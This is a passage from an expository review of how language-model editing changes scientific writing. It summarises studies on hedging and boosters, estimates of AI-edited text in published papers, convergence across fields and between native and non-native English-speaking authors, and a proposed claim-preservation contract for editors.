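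Fields would become more alike in how strongly they state claims if the same model weakened bold claims and strengthened cautious ones. The two studies are consistent with this but do not test it, because neither gave a model the same task across fields that differ in how boldly they state results. Researchers could test it by having a model polish abstracts from mathematics, medicine and history, then counting the claims it strengthened and softened in each field.

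The studies' findings on light edits also seem to conflict. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports large changes even from requests for minimal or grammar-only edits, while Liao and colleagues found that polishing added no ungrounded qualifications. Much of the difference comes from the instructions. A prompt to rewrite an essay, or to fix its grammar with an expert's comments on its content provided, invites more changes than "Please polish it".

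The studies also used different measures. If a model replaced half the adjectives in a paragraph without adding a qualification, only the essay study's measures would detect the change. The texts may also have contributed to the difference, because a student's first draft leaves more to improve than computer science paragraphs that the authors, and probably referees, had already worked over. Both findings can therefore be true. Light editing by a model can change the wording a good deal and usually leaves most claims in place, though polishing softened 3 to 11% of them.

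### Fixing the claims before editing

If the outcome depends so much on the request, authors might protect their claims by stating in advance what an editor may not change. Rudkin proposed a framework for this in October 2026, for use with human editors as well as AI. It ranks the considerations that can conflict during revision:

1. the evidence and the correctness of the mathematics or statistics
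2. a *claim-preservation contract* for the paper
3. the requirements of the journal, editor and referees
4. the journal's usual style
5. general writing advice
6. the author's or group's own preferences

When two considerations conflict, the higher one takes priority. The contract is a short record of what the paper may and may not claim, how far the design supports inference, which qualifications must stay, and which terms are not interchangeable.

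For the invented study of a social programme, the contract allows "is associated with" and forbids "reduces". The sentence explaining that participants did not enter the programme at random stays, even though "associated" already implies some caution, because the contract takes priority over brevity. Alternating "exposure" and "participation" to avoid repetition would also break the contract, because the study uses the words for two different things.

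The contract could also protect a field's conventions. A particle physicist could list "evidence for" and "observation of" as fixed terms, and a historian could mark the "probably" in a causal claim as a required qualification. But the author would have to know which words to protect, and newcomers to a field are the least likely to know.

A contract can also protect a mistake: if the authors write an overstated result into it, an editor that follows the contract will preserve the overstatement. Rudkin puts evidence first to prevent this, but someone still has to notice the problem, and a model that sees only one paragraph often can't. In GPT-6 Astra's rewrites, the doctoral students most clearly approved of the changes to overstated claims, and a strict contract might have blocked those changes.

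Rudkin describes an alternative by Nussbaum and Bekerman (2026), who require a human draft and then let AI point out problems but not decide what the evidence means. Authors would still benefit from criticism but would choose the wording themselves. Liao and colleagues' results offer some support for separating criticism from revision, since OpenAI's models retracted the most claims when they revised a paragraph to satisfy their own criticism.

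Nobody has tested whether Rudkin's framework works, as the paper acknowledges, and its examples are invented. The closest evidence comes from the prompt that told models to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants. GPT-6 Astra still softened nearly a third of the claims. A full contract gives far more specific instructions than that one sentence, so it might work better. In a fair trial, models would revise papers from several fields with and without a contract, and specialists in each field would count the claims that changed without good reason and the overstatements that remained.

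## What has changed in published papers since 2022

Experiments show how a model changes a text. The effect of such changes on the literature depends on how much published text models have edited and how many of the edits authors kept.

### How much text models have edited

Software can estimate what share of a large collection of papers was edited by models, although it cannot reliably detect whether a model edited a particular paper. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the sentences people write and in 11% of the sentences a model rewrites. If the word now appears in 3% of the collection's sentences, models have probably rewritten about a fifth of them, because (3 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.2.

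In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to many words at once in 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They tested the method on mixtures of human and model-edited sentences in known proportions, and every estimate was within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. The table gives the share of sentences that models had substantially altered by September 2024.

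| Field | Abstracts | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| *Nature* and related journals | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.1% |

The method also gave shares of 2.4 to 3.4% for November 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, so the true figures may be two or three percentage points lower. The figures leave out basic corrections of spelling and grammar, so more authors used AI than the table shows. In computer science, models had edited more of the sections where authors state and interpret their claims (abstracts, introductions, literature reviews and conclusions) than of the methods and experiments.

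Kobak and colleagues (2025) estimated AI use in biomedical abstracts without examples of model-written text. They looked for words that had suddenly become more common than in earlier years, according to The Language Closet's *How has LLM use impacted the language of scientific writing?* During the pandemic these were mostly words about a subject, such as "respiratory", but in 2024 they were mostly words of style, and two-thirds were verbs. Kobak and colleagues concluded that authors had used a model on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. This is a minimum because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words. The minimum was about 7% in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* and 21% in journals from the publisher MDPI. It was higher in computational, environmental and healthcare research than in ecology.

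When several words common in AI-generated text appear together in the same papers, that is stronger evidence of AI use than a rise in one word, which can spread by fashion alone. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked 12 such words across six databases, including the full text of 2.4 million biomedical papers. The share of papers containing "delve" that also contained "underscore" rose from about 7% in 2022 to 59% in 2024. Such a jump is hard to explain unless the words came from a common source.

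Estimates of this kind go out of date quickly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* tracked 17 marker words in the proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, 11 of them were more than twice as common as in 2021 and 2022, but by 2026 only 6 still were. "Delve" had returned to its old rate, while "underscore" was about ten times as common as in 2022. Estimates based on marker words from 2023 models could therefore show AI use falling in 2026 even if it had grown. The share of edited text is very likely higher now than Liang and colleagues found for 2024. The share of biomedical papers containing "underscore" was still rising in 2025, when it reached nearly 30%, up from about 3% in 2022.

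### Words that affect claims

Most marker words have little to do with evidence, but some related words do. Kousha and Thelwall compared each marker word with a synonym they expected to be more stable. One synonym was the booster "demonstrate", which appeared in the title, abstract or keywords of 14.1% of papers in 2022 and 20.4% in 2024. The share with "reveal" rose from 12.0% to 16.0%. Longer abstracts would raise the figures for every word, but the share with "investigate", which doesn't describe a result, rose only from 17.8% to 19.4%.

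Galpin, Anderson and Juzek (2025), in *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English*, found that favored words mostly did not replace their synonyms in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. "Underscore" became almost nine times as common, but "emphasize" and "highlight" also rose, by 181% and 79%. Authors were telling readers more often that something mattered, so the content of abstracts changed as well as their vocabulary. "Important" was an exception, falling by 23%.

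The same abstracts give mixed evidence on whether claims have become stronger. Use of "demonstrate" rose by 20%, but use of the booster "clearly" declined, and ChatGPT also used "clearly" less when it rewrote abstracts from 2020. The adjective "potential" rose from 476 to 609 uses per million words. It is often a hedge, as in "a potential treatment", but authors can also use it to advertise a benefit that nobody has shown. Single words are too ambiguous to show whether biomedical authors have become less cautious.

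### Little change in 2.5 million papers

Comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT can mistake an old trend for an effect of AI. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tried to avoid this. They analyzed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, the health sciences and the life sciences. For each measure, they fitted a line that could bend in 2022:

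value = *a* + *b*₁ × (year − 2015) + *b*₂ × (number of years after 2022)

Here *b*₁ is the yearly change up to 2022, and *b*₂ is how much that rate changed afterwards. If a measure fell by 2 a year both before and after 2022, *b*₂ is zero and there is no sign of an effect of AI. Each line is fitted to 11 yearly values, only three of them from after 2022, so the design can easily miss a small or recent change.

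The researchers first applied this test to 14,484 common English words. After 2022, 796 of them surged, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined. The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. Use of the main surging words roughly doubled between 2015 and 2025 in both the abstracts and the bodies of papers.

The affected words make up 7% of the everyday vocabulary that Bekkerman and colleagues tested. This figure is more informative than the researchers' own comparison with the many millions of different words in the papers they studied, which led them to call the affected vocabulary negligible. English has far fewer words than that, so most of those millions must be names, technical terms, notation and errors in extracting the text.

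Some of the words whose frequency changed most are verbs for reporting results. "Establish" and "confirm" became much more common, while "show" declined. If authors or their models replaced "the results show" with "the results establish", many claims became stronger. We cannot tell from word counts whether this happened, because "establish" is also used in phrases such as "we established a cell line".

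#### Variety within a paper and between papers

Bekkerman and colleagues measured lexical diversity by sliding a 50-word window through each paper and averaging the share of different words in it. A window with 40 different words scores 0.8. None of the five fields had a statistically significant change in trend after 2022. The estimated change was toward more variety in all five, and in mathematics and physics it narrowly missed the study's strict threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.012 and 0.013).

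*How Did Writing Change At CHI* found a clearer increase in vocabulary variety. One measure of how long a text runs before repeating words rose 19% between the 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 conferences. The paper treats this as evidence against Sourati and colleagues' claim that AI makes writing more uniform.

However, these measures concern repetition within a paper. If every author adopted the same rich vocabulary, each paper would score higher even as the papers became more alike.

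Phrases shared between papers are more direct evidence. The CHI study drew 25 papers at a time from each year and counted the four-word sequences that occurred in at least two of them. These made up 0.37 to 0.41% of all distinct four-word sequences between 2009 and 2020. The share was 0.42 to 0.45% each year from 2021 to 2025, then fell to 0.39% in 2026. Shared phrasing increased slightly, but the increase began before ChatGPT existed and disappeared in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest.

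Bekkerman and colleagues also compared papers with one another, using a measure of how far their terms overlap. Let *P* and *Q* be the shares of each term in two papers, and let *M* be the average of *P* and *Q*. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the papers is

distance = √(½ D(*P*, *M*) + ½ D(*Q*, *M*))

where D(*P*, *M*) is the sum of *P* × log₂(*P*/*M*) over all terms. The distance is 0 if the papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. Suppose one paper divides its terms equally between "neuron" and "synapse", and another divides them equally between "synapse" and "dopamine". Each D is then 0.5, so the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. Two randomly chosen papers from the same field usually share far less than this, and the average distance is around 0.98.

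The researchers averaged this distance over 100,000 random pairs of papers for each field and year. In computer science, the average fell by 0.016 over the decade as more of the field turned to machine learning. The fall began long before ChatGPT and slowed after 2022. The average hardly changed in mathematics and physics.

In the health and life sciences, papers appeared to converge much faster after 2022, largely because publishers had made standard statements about licenses, data and funding more uniform. When the researchers removed 105 phrases from such statements, most of the change disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant. The CHI study had a similar problem. The publisher's permission notice appeared in 20 of 25 sampled papers from 2020 but in 6% of papers from 2019, which created a false trend in shared phrasing until the researchers deleted the notice.

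The filter may have removed too much for studying standards of evidence. Its 105 phrases include "study design", "statistical analysis", "quality control" and "informed consent". If biomedical researchers had started to describe their methods in more similar ways, deleting these phrases would hide part of that change.

The filtered results also don't rule out a change. In the health sciences, they still favored a faster decline over no change in the trend by about 7 to 1, but only because of the figure for 2025. In the life sciences, the data could not exclude an extra fall of 0.0044 by 2025, which over three years is nearly as fast as the long decline in computer science.

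An average over random pairs can also miss convergence among papers on the same topic, because such pairs are a tiny fraction of the total. Liang and colleagues compared each computer science abstract with the one closest to it in meaning. Models had edited 23.0% of sentences in the half of abstracts with the closest neighbors and 18.7% in the other half. Researchers in crowded areas may use AI more, perhaps because they are racing to publish. But papers with high and low AI use were about equally close to papers from 2022, and the difference between them was larger when the team looked only at papers from 2023. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI use made some papers more alike.

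#### How papers are organized

Bekkerman and colleagues examined the section headings of 437,980 papers, all in computer science. The share with an abstract, introduction, related work, conclusion and references, in that order, rose from 25% in 2015 to 55% in 2025. The share using a longer template, with sections on the method and experiments before the conclusion, rose from 1% to 19%. Both trends were well under way before 2022, and the researchers saw no disruption when ChatGPT arrived.

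The growth of machine learning may explain part of this convergence, since a paper on a new neural network nearly always needs an experiments section, while a paper that proves a theorem about algorithms may not.

#### What the study leaves out

Bekkerman and colleagues show that several broad features of scientific writing roughly followed their earlier trends. But they did not count hedges or boosters, so their results provide almost no evidence about how strongly papers state their claims. They also left out the social sciences and humanities, where authors express much of their standard of evidence in words. And they measured distances only between papers in the same discipline, so they would not have detected physics and biology papers becoming more alike.

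### Hedging in machine learning abstracts

*SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compares 44,946 papers from four leading machine learning and language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, split by whether they were submitted before or after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts, the combined frequency of ten hedges, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of seven assertive verbs, including "demonstrate" and "prove", barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

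These abstracts contained very few hedges to begin with. At an average length of 177 words, the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. A change in the mix of conferences alone does not explain the drop, because hedges also fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, the two conferences with papers from both periods.

Jang and colleagues argue that the pattern is evidence of AI use. They reason that if researchers had become more confident, they would have used more assertive words as well as fewer hedges. But Yang and Guo found the same pattern in physics and mechanical engineering papers from before ChatGPT, so it can arise without AI.

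The stable total for assertive verbs could also hide a change in claim strength. The list includes "show", "demonstrate", "establish" and "confirm", so replacing "show" with "establish" would leave the total the same. Such replacements are plausible, because Bekkerman and colleagues found that "show" had declined while "establish" and "confirm" had surged.

#### Could editing alone explain the fall?

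A simple calculation limits how much of the fall direct editing could have caused. Suppose the average text would contain *h* hedges per 1,000 words without AI. Models edit a share *p* of the text, and the edited part loses a share *d* of its hedges. The new average is

(1 − *p*) × *h* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h* = *h* × (1 − *pd*)

The average therefore falls by *p* times *d*. An edited text can lose at most all its hedges, so *d* is at most 1 and the fall is at most *p*.

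Liang and colleagues estimated *p*, the share of sentences edited with AI, at 22.5% for computer science abstracts in September 2024. Hedging fell by 22.8%, slightly more than it would have if AI had removed every hedge from every edited sentence. The table shows how the calculation changes if edited text keeps some of its hedges.

| Share of hedges that edited text loses (*d*) | Fall in hedging if *p* is 22.5% | *p* needed for a fall of 22.8% |
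|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.5% | 23% |
| 65% | 14.6% | 35% |
| 50% | 11.3% | 46% |
| 25% | 5.6% | 91% |

A 65% loss is about the difference between GPT-4's and students' essays in Jiang and Hyland's comparison. GPT-4 wrote those essays from scratch, so a model that only polished an abstract would probably remove a smaller share.

The two figures cover slightly different periods. About 43% of the later papers in *SciZoom* come from 2025 conferences, while Liang and colleagues' estimates stop in September 2024. Suppose models had edited 22.5% of the text in all papers from 2023 and 2024, a generous assumption since AI use was still growing then. If edited text lost half its hedges, models would need to have edited about three-quarters of the text in the 2025 papers to produce the whole fall in hedging. That may be possible in machine learning, where researchers were among the first to adopt these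 tools, but it would be a very steep increase in one year.

The fall could also exceed the limit of *p* if the authors who used AI were those who would otherwise have hedged most. Authors who picked up a less cautious style from edited papers would add to the fall without using a model themselves. And *p* leaves out light corrections, some of which may have removed a "may" or a "possibly".

The earlier decline in hedging seems too slow to explain much of the rest. The fastest decline Yang and Guo found between 1990 and 2020 was in education, where hedging fell by 30%, or a little over 1% a year. At that rate, it would fall by only 3 or 4% in the roughly three years from the middle of one *SciZoom* period to the middle of the next. Hedging in physics declined less than a third as fast.

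However, hedging may already have been falling faster in machine learning before ChatGPT. Jang and colleagues compare only two periods, so they cannot show whether it was falling between 2020 and 2022. Yearly figures would help show this. If hedges had been dropping by 7 or 8% a year before ChatGPT, that trend would account for the whole decline. The topics of the papers also changed over these years, and abstracts that announce a new benchmark may need fewer hedges than abstracts that explain why a method works.

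AI editing probably contributed to the fall, but its share is unknown and may well be less than half.

#### Other evidence from computing

In full papers at CHI, by contrast, hedges stayed almost level, at 95.9 per 10,000 words in 2021–2023 and 97.8 in 2024–2026, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI*. Boosters rose from 42.5 to 49.4, the largest change between neighboring three-year periods in the conference's history. Hedging had not declined over the long term either, since the rate was 98 in 1982.

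The two studies may disagree because one covers abstracts and the other whole papers. An abstract makes up only 1 or 2% of a paper, so removing every hedge from it would have little effect on the rate for the full text. The fields also differ, since many CHI papers report interviews and observations of users. The studies use different word lists too, so their rates are not directly comparable.

The studies do show the same shift from caution toward assertion. In CHI papers, hedges per booster fell by about 12%, from 2.26 to 1.98. In the machine learning abstracts, hedges per assertive verb fell by more than a fifth. It is hard to tell how much of the shift at CHI is due to AI, because word length and several other features of CHI papers began to change in 2021 or 2022, before authors could have used ChatGPT, and the conference abolished its page limits in 2021.

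*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* gives better evidence that AI affected style, because it compared changes in published papers with a model's edits. The researchers studied 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the earlier ones. General words of the kind GPT-3.5 added, such as "utilize" and "comprehensive", were more common in the later papers. The changes in technical terms had almost no overlap with the model's edits, as expected if they came from new research topics.

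The overall change in style was small. Given one passage from each period, a statistical model using 24 features of style would identify the later one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same features separated the polished passages from their originals much more clearly. This is consistent with language models having edited only part of the text in the literature.

The study also found that adverbial clauses were more common in the later papers and in GPT-3.5's edits. Such clauses can limit a claim without any of the words usually counted as hedges, as in "the method works well when the training set is large". If models replace "may" with clauses like this, a count of hedges will make the edited text look less cautious than it is. But adverbial clauses can also give reasons or describe a procedure, so a rise in them does not show that authors became more careful.

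### Evidence that compares fields

The three studies of computing papers each cover one area of research, so they cannot show whether fields are becoming more alike. Kousha and Thelwall come closer, with figures for 27 subject areas, including the social sciences and humanities. They report that the use of marker words grew much faster in science and engineering, but those fields started from very low levels, so even a modest absolute increase produced a very large percentage increase.

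The word "underscore" illustrates why the choice of measure matters. The environmental science figures are as published, and the 2022 mathematics figure is calculated from the published growth rate.

| Share of papers with "underscore" in the title, abstract or keywords | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental science | 0.26% | 3.84% |
| Mathematics | 0.04% | 1.26% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.22 | 2.58 |
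| Ratio | 7 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The figures show at most that mathematicians and environmental scientists have both taken up "underscore", a word that was once rare in their fields. They don't establish that the fields are converging, because the ratio between their rates of use more than halved while the difference became about 12 times as large. "Underscore" is also a poor guide to epistemic norms, since using it neither expresses nor violates a standard of evidence in mathematics.

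Liang and colleagues also show that fields use AI to very different extents. Uneven use can widen the differences between fields even if models edit every paper in the same way. In Hyland's sample, electrical engineers used 9.6 hedges per 1,000 words and sociologists used 14.7. Suppose models edit 18% of the text in electrical engineering and 9% in sociology, and edited text loses half its hedges. The rates then fall to 8.7 and 14.0, and the gap grows from 5.1 to 5.3. If sociologists later used AI as much as engineers, the gap would shrink to 4.6. A study covering 2022 to 2024 could therefore find fields moving apart even if continued AI adoption later brought them closer together.

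Bekkerman and colleagues report the number of references per paper, one relevant convention, for all five disciplines. After 2022, it grew by about 3.1 a year in the life sciences, 2.6 in the health sciences, 0.4 in computer science, 0.2 in physics and less than 0.1 in mathematics. In Hyland and Jiang's sample, biologists already cited more than researchers in the other fields. If that was also true of the papers Bekkerman and colleagues studied, citation habits have been moving further apart since 2022.

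The researchers could run a much better test on the same collection by pairing papers from different disciplines and checking whether the distance between them fell faster after 2022 than the distance between papers in the same discipline. Shared terminology would be a problem, because biologists who adopt machine learning will write about neural networks however they phrase their claims. Counting hedges, boosters and reporting verbs in each discipline for every year since 2015 would avoid most of that problem and show directly whether the disciplines' averages have moved toward one another. Papers in sociology, history and philosophy would have to come from another collection.

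## Whose English the shared style is

AI use differs between countries as well as between fields. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...*, estimated the share of AI-generated sentences in more than two million biomedical papers. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, that share rose by 3.5 percentage points in papers from the Netherlands, which ranked first among countries for adults' English proficiency, and by 10.2 points in papers from China, which ranked 91st. If models shift their users' writing toward one style, the writing of people working in a second language will probably change most.

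### Similarity to American papers

Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science*, tested whether that style is American. They measured how closely papers from non-English-speaking countries resembled American ones, using 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024 in Scopus, a large database of scientific publications.

They compared the papers using *text embeddings*. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, turns each text into a list of numbers that work like coordinates, so texts with similar wording and content end up close together. The method therefore measures style and topic together. In the life sciences, for example, similarity to American papers fell in 2023, probably because researchers everywhere had been writing about COVID-19 and then returned to their usual subjects.

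To separate the effect of AI from such shifts, the researchers used a *difference-in-differences* design. They flagged a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained a typical AI word that had become at least four times as common in its field since 2021. They then checked whether the gap in similarity scores between flagged and unflagged papers had grown since 2022. Suppose flagged papers rose from 0.814 in 2022 to 0.822 in 2024, while unflagged papers rose from 0.810 to 0.814. The increases are 0.008 and 0.004, so the estimated effect of AI is the difference between them, 0.004.

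The scores in this example are invented, but 0.004 is the study's actual estimate for 2024. It is small, since the average similarity was already above 0.8. For comparison, papers with a co-author in an English-speaking country scored about 0.003 higher than papers without one. The researchers estimated effects for groups of countries rather than single ones:

| Papers from non-English-speaking countries | Extra rise in similarity by 2024 |
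|---|---|
| All authors in one country | 0.005 |
| Authors in several countries | 0.003 |
| One country, language close to English | 0.004 |
| One country, language distant from English | 0.005 |
| Engineering and technology | 0.005 |
| Life sciences | 0.004 |
| Physical sciences | 0.004 |
| Social sciences | 0.002 |

The effect was largest where authors probably had the most trouble with English. It also held when the researchers compared papers only with American papers from 2021, so it does not depend on Americans having adopted the same models.

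One check, which required two AI words instead of one to flag a paper, is less reassuring. The effect was smaller and appeared only in 2024, even though the stricter rule should identify AI-edited papers more reliably and so give a larger effect. The flagged papers may also come from different kinds of authors in different years, since a person who wrote "intricate" in 2021 chose the word without ChatGPT.

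### Moving toward established authors

Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, studied 627,384 papers posted on the repository arXiv between 2021 and 2023. They had GPT-3.5 revise abstracts from before ChatGPT and trained classifiers to recognize the revisions. They then compared the words in different groups' abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, junior authors whose abstracts the classifiers flagged wrote more like senior authors, and flagged non-native speakers wrote more like native speakers. Authors whose abstracts were not flagged showed no such convergence.

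This result is partly circular, because the classifiers flag abstracts that read like GPT's revisions, and such abstracts will tend to resemble one another. Junior authors who used GPT also still wrote less like senior authors than junior authors who did not use it did, perhaps because weaker writers were more likely to seek help.

GPT's revisions matched senior authors' habits on 8 of 11 features, including shorter abstracts and more use of the present tense. The present tense suits theorems, but in medicine it would weaken the convention of reporting trial results in the past tense. The revisions also contained about a third fewer hedges, but most of the prompts shortened the text by more than a quarter, so hedges per word fell by only about a tenth. The prompt for a comprehensive revision shortened the text less, and hedges per word fell by about a quarter.

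*Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025), an IZA Institute of Labor Economics paper, examined 1.25 million abstracts from the same repository. The researchers used GPT-4o to guess from names whether authors were native English speakers. A check of 100 names found 11 apparent errors. They then used the trends before ChatGPT to forecast how the abstracts would have developed without it, and compared the forecasts with the actual abstracts.

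One of their measures was lexical diversity, the number of different words in an abstract divided by its total number of words. Another used the length of words and sentences to estimate the American school grade a reader would need to understand the abstract. The table shows how far each measure exceeded the forecast in October and November 2024.

| Authors | Lexical diversity | Reading level in school grades |
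|---|---|---|
| All native speakers | +0.005 | +0.56 |
| Mixed | +0.012 | +0.63 |
| All non-native speakers | +0.017 | +0.88 |

Non-native speakers started with the lowest lexical diversity and ended with the highest, while the change for native speakers could be due to chance. The gap that closed was tiny. Native speakers averaged 0.634 over the whole period and non-native speakers 0.628, and individual abstracts varied far more than that. The groups moved apart in reading level because non-native speakers' abstracts became the most complex, but they converged on a different readability formula that gives more weight to complex words.

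Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, also found different groups' writing diverging. They compared 2.47 million abstracts by authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions with 331,000 by authors with English names at American and British ones. In 2024, the Chinese group's words became longer and its sentences shorter relative to the other group's. Japanese and Korean authors showed similar changes, while German and French authors changed little or inconsistently.

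The researchers also had ChatGPT polish older abstracts from both groups. Both sets shifted in the same direction, and the differences between them largely remained. This suggests that models have their own style, which differs from how native speakers naturally write. Authors who rely on models most could then shift beyond American English toward that style.

### Traces of a native language

A more direct test for convergence is whether software can still identify an author's native language. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two language models to do this and tested them on 1,200 abstracts of language-technology papers from eight groups of authors, with American and British English counted as separate groups.

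They scored the models by F1, which combines *recall*, the share of (say) Japanese authors' abstracts that a model finds, with *precision*, the share of its "Japanese" labels that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that finds 60% of these abstracts and is right 90% of the time scores 0.72. Random guessing among the eight groups would score about 0.125.

| Period | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 |
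|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 0.726 | 0.715 |
| 2016–2022 | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.620 | 0.598 |

The scores fell by 11 to 12 points in all, 9 to 10 of them before 2023. The later drop is small enough to be due to chance. Utami and Sasano link the earlier drop to neural machine translation, which Google introduced in 2016, making fluent translation of whole sentences widely available.

Changes in topic may also have contributed. Researchers in language technology often study their own language, so an abstract about Japanese grammar is a strong clue to its author's background. If such papers became rarer, the scores would fall even if nobody's style changed. The samples were also small, with 50 abstracts for each group and period, some of them duplicates.

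The decline varied widely between groups. Qwen3's score for Japanese authors fell from 0.758 to 0.462, while its score for Chinese authors hardly changed. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use Chinese models, which could standardize English differently, but they have no direct evidence. Lin and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen changed abstracts in the same general direction as ChatGPT did.

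British authors' writing also became less distinctive. Gemma 3's score for them fell from 0.565 to 0.235, and it mostly misclassified them as American. When GPT-4o rewrote abstracts from 2015 or earlier, Qwen3's recall fell from 56% to 11% for British authors and rose from 70% to 77% for Americans.

Yet the shared style is not simply American. European authors came to use articles such as "the" less often, moving toward the low rates once typical of East Asian authors. Utami and Sasano interpret this as a shift toward a neutral style that language models tend to produce.

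### Fairer access or a lost way of arguing

Whatever its origin, a common style could make publishing fairer. Dalaman and colleagues cite research by Amano and others in which non-native speakers took 51% longer to write a paper and were asked to revise 12.5 times as often. They also cite a study of Colombian biologists in which writing a paper in English took about 97 hours longer than writing one in Spanish.

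Researchers used to deal with this by spending time in the United States or Britain, or by paying an editor. Filimonovic and colleagues argue that AI now offers some of the same help at little cost, so readers can judge the research instead of the English. Consistent with this argument, Liu and colleagues found larger increases in AI use among less-cited scientists and at lower-ranked institutions, where paid editing is probably harder to obtain. But these studies measured the text of papers that were already public and did not follow manuscripts through review to see whether AI help made acceptance more likely.

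However, authors may lose ways of arguing that they learned in another academic culture. According to Dontcheva Navratilova, writers express certainty differently across cultures because rhetorical conventions differ, and across disciplines because subject matter and methods of argument differ. A model that edits every author toward one norm could erase the cultural differences even if it preserves the disciplinary ones.

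The best experimental evidence for this concern comes from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), in which 118 Indians and Americans wrote in English about topics such as food and rituals. Suggestions from GPT-4o moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. They also raised the Americans' productivity more, the opposite of an equalizing effect. But a model has much more room to change the content of a personal essay about a ritual than that of a results section.

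Authors might also lose contact with colleagues abroad. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, studied 109,393 articles published in *PLOS ONE* between 2019 and 2025. Among articles whose first author worked outside the main English-speaking countries, the share with a co-author in one of those countries fell from 17.8% to 12.2%. If AI has replaced co-authors who mainly corrected the English, some teams may have lost someone who would also have questioned their claims.

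But the decline may simply reflect a change in where lead authors are based. Between 2022 and 2025, articles led by authors in Asia rose from 5,452 to 8,273, while those led from non-English-speaking Europe fell from 3,293 to 2,511. If Asian teams collaborate with English-speaking countries less than these European teams do, the overall share would fall even if no team changed its habits.

The fairness argument seems stronger for polishing, at least in the natural sciences. The features that Utami and Sasano tracked, such as the use of articles, have little to do with how an author argues, so losing them matters little. English-language journals also expected authors to follow English conventions long before ChatGPT. The loss could be greater when a model drafts the argument, or in fields such as history, where the argument depends more on the prose. The studies described here rarely cover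 those fields. None of them measured how authors from different cultures build an argument, so they cannot show how much of that variety AI has removed.

### Language groups and fields

Even complete convergence between native and non-native speakers would say little about whether fields are converging. Suppose that half the authors in each of two fields are native speakers, and that the groups use the following numbers of hedges per 1,000 words:

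| | Field A, native | Field A, non-native | Field B, native | Field B, non-native | Gap between field averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 16 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Non-native speakers match native speakers in their own field | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Everyone adopts the same style | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The difference between language groups disappears in both of the last two rows. In one, non-native speakers have learned their own field's conventions from AI, and the fields have become more distinct. In the other, the fields' conventions have vanished. Comparing language groups only within fields cannot distinguish these outcomes.

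None of the studies above separates them. Filimonovic and colleagues compared each paper with American papers in its own field. Cong and Zhu measured the convergence between junior and senior authors in each discipline and found little or none in mathematics, but they did not test whether the disciplines had moved closer to each other. Dalaman and colleagues controlled for discipline to check that it did not explain the differences between language groups. Utami and Sasano tested papers from only one field.

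Lin and colleagues come closest, since they tracked all 26 of their subfields and found the same direction of change in each, but fields that move in the same direction can stay equally far apart. One result hints at convergence. The social sciences had the simplest vocabulary of the four broad domains, and they also showed the largest increase in the length and complexity of Chinese authors' words relative to those of American and British authors. This may have brought the vocabulary of the social sciences closer to that of the other domains.

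Older research suggests that field matters more than language for many conventions. *Modalité épistémique et discours scientifique*, a thesis on how researchers express uncertainty, covers linguistics and medicine in French, Norwegian and English, which makes it possible to separate the effects of field and language. In the larger collection of 450 articles from which the thesis draws, which also includes economics, field explained more of the variation than language did for most features, although language also strongly influenced pronouns and negation. Norwegian medical articles were more like English medical articles than like Norwegian linguistics articles. AI could therefore remove many differences between language groups and leave most differences between fields in place.

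Researchers could use Filimonovic and colleagues' data to measure how similar each AI-assisted paper is to American papers in its own field and in other fields. If similarity rose only within the paper's own field, authors would be learning that field's style. If it rose equally in other fields, AI would be pulling authors toward a general style of scientific English, and the differences between fields would be at risk.

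## What happens to citation when models suggest the references

Researchers can also ask a model which papers to cite, and its answer may change a paper's evidence as well as its wording. A paper on a new insomnia treatment might cite one study to credit the inventor of a sleep questionnaire, another to support the claim that poor sleep causes accidents, a third to show which theory of insomnia the authors accept, and a fourth because a similar treatment failed in a trial. Without the citation to the failed trial, the new treatment would look more promising than the evidence warrants.

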